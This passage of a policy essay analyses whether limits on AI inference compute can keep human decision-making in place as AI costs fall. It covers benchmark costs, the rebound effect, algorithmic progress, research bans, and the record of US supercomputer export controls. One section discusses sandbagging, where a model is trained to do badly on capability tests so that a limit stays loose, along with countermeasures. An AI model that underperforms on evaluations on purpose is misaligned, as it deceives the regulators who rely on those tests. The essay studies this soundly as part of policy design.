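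An annual spending limit would not have blocked the ability, but a company with $1 million to spend could have solved only about 200 puzzles at the higher setting. By early 2026, the same money bought nearly two million attempts with a better model.

The limit might have made less difference to ordinary customers than these figures suggest, because OpenAI never sold the o3 preview that ARC Prize had tested. The limit would have delayed OpenAI's own use of the preview more than anyone else's. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) tested the o3 that went on sale in April 2025, a different model with less computation available per question. That model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

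The preview's dollar cost is also uncertain. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported in spring 2025 that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the expensive setting from about $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000. The current figure of $4,560 assumes the $80 per million tokens charged for a later model, o3-pro. The token count, about 57 million per puzzle, is more certain. If the preview needed 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, like the example model in the first section, one puzzle took about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, as much computation as 1,100 insurance claims. OpenAI has not published the real figure, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the later fall in cost came from using less computation.

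*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes most of the 390-fold improvement between the o3 preview and GPT-5.2 Pro to fewer parallel attempts rather than better algorithms. A compute-based limit loosens either way, but developers can cut 1,024 attempts to one only once, so this part of the saving won't recur. The six-attempt result is a better baseline for judging the rest. Gemini 3 Flash Preview beat it at about 1/150 of the cost. Even if Gemini made only one attempt, the drop from six attempts to one explains only a factor of six, which leaves a factor of about 25.

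The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles probably falls faster than the cost of useful work. The puzzles are short and have clear answers. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and later models were probably trained on some of them too.

The expensive results have since moved to harder tests, as the objection predicts. By July 2026 the older puzzles were nearly solved, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on them. The newer ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that single runs of this test in September 2026 cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Human players received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

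Even there, changing the software around the model lowered the cost, so a limit on the newest abilities can loosen without a new model. With ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra's best score was 62.7%, at $26,098. With OpenAI's tools for preserving the model's earlier reasoning, its best score rose to 99.9% and the cost fell to $18,817. On games that Astra solved with both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's tools.

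### Decisions that need little reasoning

The objection assumes that the delegation people most want to limit is also the most expensive, which seems wrong for many decisions. Approving a claim, ranking job applicants or refusing a loan can change somebody's life, but an experienced clerk often makes these decisions in minutes. Ord suggests that extra inference helps most with tasks that take people a long time or need methodical reasoning, and that a developer might use 1,000 times the usual amount of inference on a deep mathematics problem and nothing extra on an intuitive problem.

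Suppose an employer uses a model to rank 10,000 applicants, and the model uses 2,000 tokens on each. Ranking them all takes 20 million tokens, about a third of what the o3 preview used on one puzzle at its expensive setting. A compute limit tight enough to restrict work on such puzzles could still allow the model to make all 10,000 decisions.

This argument is based on the nature of the work, and measurements of real claims and applications would be better evidence. Some cases do take much more effort than others. A disputed fire claim may involve hundreds of pages, and a company may pay for several independent checks if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. But the study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that small models already answer most everyday questions well, so it seems unlikely that routine decisions will generally need the most expensive systems.

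A cap per task would at least target expensive work without affecting routine work, but it would be easy to avoid if the regulator counted each request separately. The o3 preview's 57 million tokens came from 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 tokens each, little more than the 50,000 assumed for an insurance claim. The regulator would have to recognise that all 1,024 attempts belonged to the same task.

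The objection is stronger for long-running agents. An agent that manages a project for weeks makes many decisions in sequence, and people may find it hard to reconstruct why it made them. If such work remains expensive, a fixed limit restrains an important kind of delegation. At the rates Epoch gives, though, it restrains any particular kind of project for only a few years.

### AI research as a possible exception

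AI companies have good reason to use their most expensive systems for their own research, because a small improvement in the next model can be worth a great deal. They can also use new models before anyone else. An inference limit could therefore restrain automated AI research more than it restrains an insurer's use of AI.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and development tasks between June and July 2026. The average cost of one attempt at a task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest score, 0.790, counting the best of three attempts at each task, which together cost about $270 per task.

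At $3 per chip-hour, the 50,000 research chips in the AI Futures Project's example are worth about $1.3 billion a year. At public prices, that would buy about 15 million attempts by Opus 4.7 at tasks like these, compared with the 39 billion small tasks calculated earlier. The company would get more than 15 million attempts because it would pay less than the public price for its own model. Even so, long research tasks use up a compute limit much faster than insurance claims do.

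Even so, slightly weaker research agents were much cheaper. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per attempt, less than a fifth of what Opus cost. A company that accepted the lower score could make about 80 million attempts with the same budget. That choice would depend on how much the last few points matter in research, which the benchmark does not measure.

A temporary limit is also more useful in AI research than elsewhere. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap is meant to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, so a limit that held back new research abilities for a year would help do that. A regulator who wants people to keep deciding insurance claims gains little from a year's delay.

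### Cheaper use and greater use

When something becomes cheaper, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If use grows faster than the price falls, total spending rises, and a company that was once well below a spending limit can eventually reach it. Someone looking only at the accounts might conclude that the limit had become stricter.

Suppose a company has an AI budget of $500,000 a year and starts with 100,000 tasks at $1 each. Every year, the price per task falls by three quarters and the company wants to do eight times as many tasks.

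| Year | Price per task | Tasks wanted | Cost of those tasks | Tasks permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | 100,000 | $100,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | $0.25 | 800,000 | $200,000 | 2 million |
| 2 | $0.063 | 6.4 million | $400,000 | 8 million |
| 3 | $0.016 | 51 million | $800,000 | 32 million |

In the third year the limit restricts the company for the first time, and the company has to give up 19 million tasks. It still delegates 320 times as many as it did at the start. If the price falls fourfold again, the limit will permit 128 million tasks the following year with no increase in spending.

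Individual jobs have grown too. Ord's February 2025 essay gives about 1,000 tokens as the length of a typical answer from a model of GPT-4's generation. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Hunyuan hy4 used 4.4 million input and output tokens per task, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro used 18 million. This compares a chat reply with a long technical task, and much of the agents' input may be text they had already processed. Still, it shows how developers have used cheaper tokens to run larger jobs.

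Figures for the whole market also suggest a rebound, although they describe capacity and prices more than use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, which would be unlikely if better efficiency had simply reduced the computation buyers needed. Chip rents rose in early 2026, which also suggests that demand outgrew supply. Both trends may have other causes, such as investors' expectations or entirely new products.

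Rebound can also weaken the objection. Once a company reaches its limit, it has to choose between expensive projects and cheap routine work. One solved terminal task by GPT-6 Astra costs as much as about 21,000 small tasks by GPT-5.6 Luna at 4 cents each. The company might still choose the terminal task if it is valuable enough. But if it has thousands of routine decisions waiting, the limit may lead it to delegate those instead, and a regulator who hoped to keep people in charge of them would get the opposite result.

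## Whether a limit would slow the gains that weaken it

The reported rates of decline in inference costs come from years when developers could use as much computation as they could pay for, and that amount grew quickly. Under a limit, efficiency gains might slow, because researchers need computation to find better methods. They might also continue, because many savings take few chips to find, or even speed up, because a company at its limit has more to gain from each saving.

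### Advances that need large experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to account for the efficiency gains in training language models between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more training computation the model then needed to reach the same quality. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9.

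At the scale of typical 2023 models, the team estimates that all the advances together save a factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributes 3.7. These two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the savings multiply. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, all the advances together might save a factor of 20. The team concludes that limits on computation, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But the largest transformer they tested had 29 million parameters, so their estimates for 2023 models are a long extrapolation.

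*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts seven well-known advances by whether their main benefit appears only with large amounts of computation. Most of its figures for the gains come from the original papers on each method.

| Advance | Saving in training computation | Main benefit appears |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 times | At large scale |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7 to 11 times | At large scale |
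| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 times | At large scale |
| Multi-query attention | None, but generates text about 12 times as fast | At large scale |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.7 times | At every scale |
| Layer normalization | 1.67 times | At every scale |
| FlashAttention | None, but runs 2 to 4 times as fast | At every scale |

Rotary position embeddings encode the order of a model's tokens, and layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Multi-query attention stores fewer keys and values, so the chip fetches less data for each new token.

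Sanderson and colleagues then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, the three advances they expected to help at every scale cut training computation by a combined factor of 3.5. Sparse attention and multi-query attention made the smaller model less efficient and had little net effect on the larger one, which fits the classification. But the combined gain from the first three advances fell to a factor of 1.8 in the larger model, so they may depend on scale too, though two small models are not enough to settle the question.

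### What it takes to discover an advance

An advance that mainly helps large models may still take little computation to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the computation used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. The example chip from the first section could do the same computation in 44 hours and would rent for about $130 over that time.

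Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a short test. About half would still have been possible if each researcher had been limited to eight H100s, half of MIRI's reporting floor. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His estimates leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models, but researchers under a cap would probably use their computation more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median requirement in 2028 will be about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be as fast as about 1,000 H100s. A cap near those levels might slow progress, although it would have made little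 difference in the past.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows how large the effect could be if progress depends on experiments. In its main model, halving the growth of computation also halves the growth of time horizons. When the contribution of human researchers is included, the reduction is about 45%. If inference efficiency responded the same way, a full halving would reduce the insurer's yearly gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold, and the limit would last 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

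However, an inference limit may not restrict experiments at all. If it caps only the computation that serves customers and staff, an AI company can move its spare chips into experiments, and efficiency may improve faster than before. A cap on all of a company's computation would prevent this, but it would also restrict much more than delegation.

### The dispute over *AI 2040*

The debate over *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also raised the question of whether discoveries need large data centres. In the plan, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Critics objected that open research might produce a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, in which case limits on large data centres would achieve little. They want governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge,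 as governments already do with nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the plan replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on computation. They also said the plan would steer companies towards improving AI through larger training runs, and that companies have less reason to look for better algorithms if they have to share them. The critics pointed out that Google had published the transformer freely, so a duty to publish may not discourage research much. Defenders also worried that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how safe AI systems are.

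The evidence on past advances partly supports each side. Small models gained much less than frontier models, which favours the defenders. But the 90% figure, like the 88% from Gundlach's team, measures where the benefits appeared. It doesn't show that only large companies could have made the discoveries. Eight chips were enough for the transformer. If researchers published every saving, an inference limit would also loosen for all companies at about the same time, because none would have to wait for a competitor's method to leak.

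### Savings that need few chips

The AI Futures Project concedes that efficiency would keep improving even under a very strict rule. The simplest option in its proposals for the United States is a temporary pause in which AI companies must use all their computation to serve outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. The project lists as one of the main pitfalls of this option that "human-driven inference efficiency improvements would continue".

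A technique can matter for running models but barely show up in studies of training. Multi-query attention, for example, cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in the original tests, with no clear saving in training, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Most of that gain comes from moving less data, so it would loosen a limit set in chip-hours much more than one set in FLOP. Engineers can also schedule requests better or improve the low-level code for an existing model without training a new one.

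Improving agent software takes even less computation. An agent is a model plus a program that gives the model tools, stores its notes, checks its work and decides what the model sees at each step. A moratorium on new data centres or large training runs would not stop developers from improving that program. Much of it is ordinary code and written instructions, which inspectors can't find by counting chips. The gains from improving it can be large, as when OpenAI's tools roughly halved GPT-6 Astra's token use on the same games.

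Testing such software often takes very little inference. If a company compares two versions of an agent on 500 tasks each, at 10^16 FLOP per task, the test takes 10^19 FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of an annual limit of 10^24 FLOP. Long agent jobs cost far more to test. The terminal benchmark described earlier averaged $48 per attempt, so 1,000 attempts would cost $48,000. A tight limit would therefore slow improvements to long-running agents more than improvements to routine work.

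Some of the most promising agent software uses more computation, for example by running a team of agents or trying many solutions and keeping the one that passes a test. This software makes new work possible but doesn't reduce the computation needed for work that a single agent already does, so it doesn't weaken a limit on that work. The savings from better instructions and fewer failures may also run out, because developers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

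### The incentive to use less

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (April 2024) that thresholds based on computation undermine themselves. American banking law imposes stricter rules on larger banks, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI developers, by contrast, already want to reduce computation because they have to pay for it, and a threshold gives them "yet another incentive" to do so.

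Ball was writing about training thresholds, but the argument is probably stronger for an inference limit. A company at its inference limit can do more work each time it reduces the compute a task needs, whereas a developer already below a training threshold gets no further benefit under that threshold from using less compute.

The insurer's case shows roughly how large this incentive is. At the example chip's rental price, a claim that takes 10^16 FLOP costs about 3.3 cents. Without a limit, the insurer would let the model settle all million claims for about $33,000 a year, and halving the computation per claim would save about $17,000. If the limit allowed enough computation for only 100,000 claims, staff would settle the rest for $20 each. Halving the computation per claim would then let the model settle another 100,000, saving $2 million in staff costs, about 120 times what the same improvement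 would save without a limit.

The insurer probably can't redesign a model, so it would have to buy the improvement from a developer. If the limit applied only to insurers in one small country, developers might not change their research for so few customers, but they would have a strong reason to if it applied to most large companies.

A limit also changes which savings companies would pursue. A company short of FLOP would give up speculative decoding and look for smaller models and shorter answers, while one short of chip-hours would keep using speculative decoding. Efficiency measured in the unit the rule limits would therefore tend to improve faster than past trends suggest.

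DeepSeek is the usual example of a company using scarce chips efficiently. American export controls restricted the chips the Chinese company could buy, and its founder said the controls were a bigger problem than money. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the company, reports that DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips and attributes its efficiency to designing software and hardware together. Sanderson and colleagues compare the model's 2.8 million chip-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse.

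The comparison shows that a shortage of chips need not stop a capable team from improving efficiency, at least when the team still has a couple of thousand of them. It doesn't prove that scarcity caused the savings, because DeepSeek-V3 came out later and had a mixture-of-experts design, and the company would have wanted low costs in any case.

### Banning efficiency research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI conclude that a limit on computation needs a limit on research. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary to prevent superintelligence. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, governments have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. A single discovery can also bring several years' progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or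 about two years' progress at the usual pace. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far fewer chips.

The draft treaty would restrict new methods for training more capable general-purpose models, or for training them with much less computation. It would also cover methods of training across scattered sites, better chip designs and advances in chip manufacturing. An international body would classify the research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

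To verify the ban, the United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they now work. They would place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons information secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. But American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. Scher and colleagues also admit that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to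 detect, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers.

A ban designed to protect an inference limit would be harder to enforce. The treaty's commentary includes inference algorithms, but it focuses mainly on research that makes models more capable or cheaper to train. It is unclear whether the treaty would cover a technique that only makes an existing model cheaper to run. Cloud companies, open-source programmers and ordinary customers all develop such techniques, so inspectors would have to watch far more than 5,000 people. They could hardly stop an insurer from writing clearer instructions for its claims agent, though they might stop a new chip or model design.

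### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems do the research, inference becomes one of its main inputs, so a limit on inference could directly slow the discovery of new efficiency gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that slow growth in inference computation could become a bottleneck even if models keep getting more capable. But each efficiency gain also lets the same limit support more AI researchers.

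Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation that helps to show which effect wins. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms and *R* the amount of research effort. Efficiency then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *R*^*λ*,

where *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find. If *λ* is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Suppose AI systems do all the research within a fixed limit *L*, and they need no other scarce input. Research effort is then proportional to *A* × *L*, and the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to

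*L*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ* + *λ* − 1).

With an illustrative *λ* of 0.5, cutting the limit to a tenth slows research to about a third of its previous pace. The effect of later efficiency gains depends on *φ*. If *φ* is 0.2, a tenfold gain in efficiency halves the pace of further gains, but if it is 0.7, the same gain raises the pace by about 60%, and a fixed limit weakens faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work that found this acceleration possible, although the evidence was mixed.

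The calculation changes if the AI researchers also need large experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computation, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computation to staff changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour can replace computation fairly easily. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, the elasticity was about zero, which means extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

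The data can't show which of these results is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and every company's research computation had to be assumed to be a constant third of its training computation. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model and says a full account of computation's role in AI research is still to come.

Even under a tight inference limit, companies would have good reason to spend part of their allowance on efficiency research. If a company gives 5% of its allowance to AI systems doing this research and they double its efficiency, the remaining 95% does 1.9 times as much work as the whole allowance did before. A regulator could forbid this use, but the methods MIRI proposes for verifying a research ban rely heavily on interviewing people and tracking their jobs. To find AI systems doing research, inspectors would have to examine what the chips are computing.

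## Ways to keep a limit in step with falling costs

A regulator can offset a fall in the computation needed per task by lowering the limit. If that computation falls by two-thirds in a year and the regulator cuts the limit by two-thirds as well, companies can delegate as much as before and no more. This requires someone who knows how fast the computation per task is falling, and someone with the power to cut the limit and the willingness to use it.

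The table compares four ways of adjusting a limit with a fifth approach, which stops using computation as the main measure.

| Method | What somebody must measure | Who can distort it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of cuts set in advance | Nothing, once the schedule is law | Anyone who lobbies over the original rate | Costs fall faster or slower than expected, and the error compounds |
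| Published cost index | The cost of a fixed set of tasks, in the limit's own unit | Providers that set prices or withhold data | The index covers different work from the work companies delegate |
| Periodic review by an authority | Whatever the law tells the authority to consider | Companies that supply the evidence | The authority acts late, or does what industry asks |
| Measured capability | What the best systems can do within the limit | Companies that do badly on tests on purpose | The tests miss cheaper methods |
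| Counting tasks, decisions or staff | Who or what did the work | Companies that classify their own work | People sign decisions that a model made |

### Cuts on a schedule

A law could cut the limit by the same factor every year. Companies would know all the future limits and could plan for them, but lawmakers would have to predict the fall in costs years ahead.

If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year and the schedule cuts the limit by a factor of *s* each year, then after *n* years the limit permits (*g*/*s*)^*n* times as much work as lawmakers intended. For example, if costs fall by a factor of 10 each year and the limit by a factor of 4, the limit is 6.25 times too loose after two years. If the two rates are swapped, it is 6.25 times too tight. In the earlier example, where a regulator wanted an insurer's model to settle one claim in ten, the first error would let the model settle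 62.5% of claims and the second would restrict it to 1.6%.

A schedule for a FLOP limit could be wrong by almost as much. If lawmakers chose the central estimate of 3 times a year and the true rate were within the GPQA Diamond interval of 1.5 to 6.8, the model could settle between 2.5% and 51% of claims after two years. After four years, it could settle anywhere from 0.6% to all of them.

The frequency of the cuts also matters. If costs fall steadily by a factor of 3 a year and the limit is cut to match once a year, the model's share rises from 10% just after each cut to 30% just before the next. Monthly cuts of about 9% would keep the share between 10% and 11%.

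Even a schedule with the right average rate would be too strict for some kinds of work and too loose for others. In the earlier example, the computation needed per claim fell by a factor of 1.5 a year for windscreen claims and 6 a year for disputed fires. If the limit tightened by a factor of 3 a year and the insurer kept dividing its computation equally, after two years the model could settle a quarter as many windscreen claims as at the start and four times as many fire claims.

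### Tying the limit to an index

A government could link the limit to a published index of what AI work costs, much as some pensions follow consumer prices. If the index fell from 100 to 40, a limit of 10^21 FLOP would become 4 × 10^20. Nobody would have to predict how fast costs will fall, but the choice of index would matter a lot, since published estimates of the yearly fall in prices range from 7% to a factor of 13 or more. A FLOP limit would also need an index of FLOP per task, and developers rarely publish the data needed for one.

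Researchers have proposed something similar for training thresholds. "Effective compute" is the computation a developer would have needed to match a model's performance using the methods of an earlier year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals to set a threshold at, for example, 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2025 reaches that threshold with 1.1 × 10^24 actual FLOP. An inference limit could use the same adjustment.

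*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) advises regulators against using effective compute for now. The effective-compute figure depends on the performance measure the regulator chooses. A model's error in predicting text is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it may be a poor guide to what the model can do in practice. Tests of useful abilities are more relevant, but scores can jump suddenly and companies can game them. Researchers also disagree about when to test a model and which prompting methods to allow. Checking the figure may require a company's confidential information, and publishing the figure could show competitors how far the company's algorithms have advanced.

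Prices are easier to observe, but providers can manipulate them. If a falling price index lowered its customers' spending limits, a provider could keep its posted prices high and offer private discounts, so the index would fall too slowly. Statisticians also revise their figures, as Zhu did with his estimate of the fall in token prices, and lawmakers would have to decide how to treat companies that had complied with a limit based on the old figures.

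Heim and Koessler describe another kind of threshold that moves automatically. A government could set it at the training computation of the largest existing model, or at a tenth of that amount. This could work for a rule meant to catch the newest models. But an inference limit tied to the largest user's computation would rise as that user bought more chips, and the limit needs to fall as inference costs fall.

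### The record on supercomputer exports

Under periodic review, officials use their judgement to set the limit. The United States did this for years with export controls on supercomputers, which other countries could use to design weapons or simulate nuclear explosions. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to particular countries. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), so the control applied to a machine's capacity, like a FLOP/s cap, rather than to how much the buyer used it.

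*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the changes. The table's figures from 1996 onward apply to a group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) |
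| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government had to change the limit in some way. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 definition of a supercomputer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gave "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the official reason for the August 2000 increase.

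Over eight years the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, or about 2.4 times a year on average. A FLOP limit on AI might have to fall at close to that pace, so an authority can change a limit quickly enough. But the changes were very uneven, with the civilian limit staying at 7,000 for three and a half years and then rising 27-fold in the next two and a half. If a regulator left an AI limit alone for three and a half years while computation per task fell threefold a year, companies could delegate 47 times as much by the end.

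Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticized how the government chose the limits. By law, the president had to tell Congress whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the president's report justifying the last increase did not adequately cover any of the three. The president's report had also predicted that machines of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002, and had listed ten companies that would make them. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making such a machine.

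The prediction had come from industry. A coalition of computer companies asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and the Commerce Department did not formally study foreign availability. Commerce officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies. Defense officials said the new level was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on what the computers could do for a foreign military. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

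The Commerce Department replied that it had consulted the other departments and analysed the world market. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that controls no longer worked, because buyers could link smaller machines into clusters. The Defense Department, however, had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. The auditors had raised a similar complaint about an earlier increase, in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that this decision relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable.

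The unit of measurement also went out of date. The Stanford study had already called MTOPS a poor measure in 1995. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO later objected that MTOPS ignored how long a computer takes to retrieve data from memory and how its processors are connected. By April 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a think tank had all urged the government to drop it. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls, citing the lack of a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them.

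In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, following an agreement among the countries that coordinate such export controls. The new measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the same measure would leave out nearly all of their computation. A law that limits AI use should therefore let the authority change how computation is measured as well as the numerical limit.

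### Review powers in AI law

The EU and California have both provided for reviews of their training thresholds. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a rule it writes itself that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The article sets no timetable and, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for adjusting the number. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, unchanged in the first year that the duties applied.

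Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may be based on a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what such a model can do. Similarly, chip prices matter when reviewing an inference limit set in dollars, but not one set in FLOP.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10^26 operations. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass any change. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, let the Secretary of Commerce update its thresholds directly.

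A fixed review date seems to help. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a study of American federal agencies, which were more likely to review a rule when they had a clear interval, such as every three years. All the agencies surveyed said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, and that this happened more often when the underlying science or technology was changing. Three years would be too long for the insurer's limit, however, because at the central rate it stops restraining the company after 2.1 years.

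### Why lowering a limit is harder

Export limits had to rise because ordinary computers eventually reached them, and computer makers, who gained from each increase, complained if the government did nothing. With a limit on AI use, companies can delegate more each year if the government does nothing, so they have little reason to ask for a review. An authority has to keep lowering the limit to hold the amount of delegation constant, and each cut can prohibit use that was lawful the day before.

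Lowering the limit as models become more efficient would hurt some companies more than others. Suppose two insurers each use their full limit of 10^21 FLOP a year to settle 100,000 claims. The first switches to a model that needs a third of the computation, and the regulator cuts the limit to a third. The first insurer's model can still settle 100,000 claims a year, but the second's can settle only about 33,000 until that insurer upgrades too. The regulator could delay the cut to give the second insurer time to upgrade, but until then the first could delegate 300,000 claims a year.

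The export record contains one prominent proposal to lower the limits. In May 1999 the Cox Committee, a House committee that had investigated technology transfers to China, recommended lower limits for China if it refused to let American officials check how buyers used the computers. Two months later the Clinton administration announced higher limits. Congress tightened the procedure by requiring exporters to give notice before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS, but every change to the licensing limits in McLoughlin and Fergusson's history is an increase.

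In 2002 the United States raised its limit on computer exports to 190,000 MTOPS while its partners kept theirs at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage, according to GAO. By contrast, a country that lowered its limit on AI use while others did not would put its own companies at a disadvantage.

Delay does more harm when a limit has to fall than when it has to rise. Congress made the president wait six months before a higher notification level took effect, during which the stricter rule stayed in force. If an AI authority had to wait six months before each cut, the looser rule would stay in force, and at the central rate companies could delegate 1.7 times as much by the time the cut took effect. Congress could reduce the delay by authorizing interim rules, which an agency puts into effect before it collects public comments.

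Lawmakers could also combine a schedule with reviews. The limit would fall automatically unless the authority published evidence that costs were falling more slowly than expected, so companies would have a reason to supply that evidence. Regular corrections would also keep the schedule's errors from compounding. In the example where costs fall tenfold a year and the limit tightens fourfold, a yearly correction would keep the limit from becoming more than 2.5 times too loose.

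### Adjusting to measured capability

A regulator could base the limit on tests of what AI systems can do. For the insurer, the regulator could run a thousand old claims through the best available systems and measure the computation used per correctly settled claim. If that came to 4 × 10^15 FLOP, a limit of 4 × 10^20 FLOP would permit the intended 100,000 claims. One test would reflect the combined gains from smaller models, shorter answers and better agent software, so the regulator would not need to estimate each one. The AI Futures Project's plan applies the same idea less directly, by adjusting companies' shares of computation to their models' test scores.

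Companies would benefit from looking inefficient. They could train a model to do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, or make ten attempts at each claim when one would be enough. To counter sandbagging, the AI Futures Project suggests keeping some test questions private and having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs of it. It also suggests training a suspect model further on the tested tasks, which may bring out hidden abilities. Wasted computation may be harder to detect than a bad score, because the answers are still correct. But the regulator can run open-weight models itself. If one of them settles a claim with 4 × 10^15 FLOP, a company that says it needs more has to explain why.

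Heim and Koessler give several reasons to distrust capability tests. Slightly rewording a question can change the result, and a model can fail a test of an ability it has. Regulators may also lack the expertise to check a company's results. These problems are most serious for dangerous abilities, because missing one could be catastrophic. Insurance claims handling is easier to test because there are many past cases with known outcomes, and a modest error does limited harm.

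A general limit would be difficult mainly because hospitals, insurers and software companies would each need a different test. A single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would be simpler, but it measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how much computation the model needs per task. A new model could have the same score as an older one and use half as much computation per insurance claim.

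### Counting decisions instead of computation

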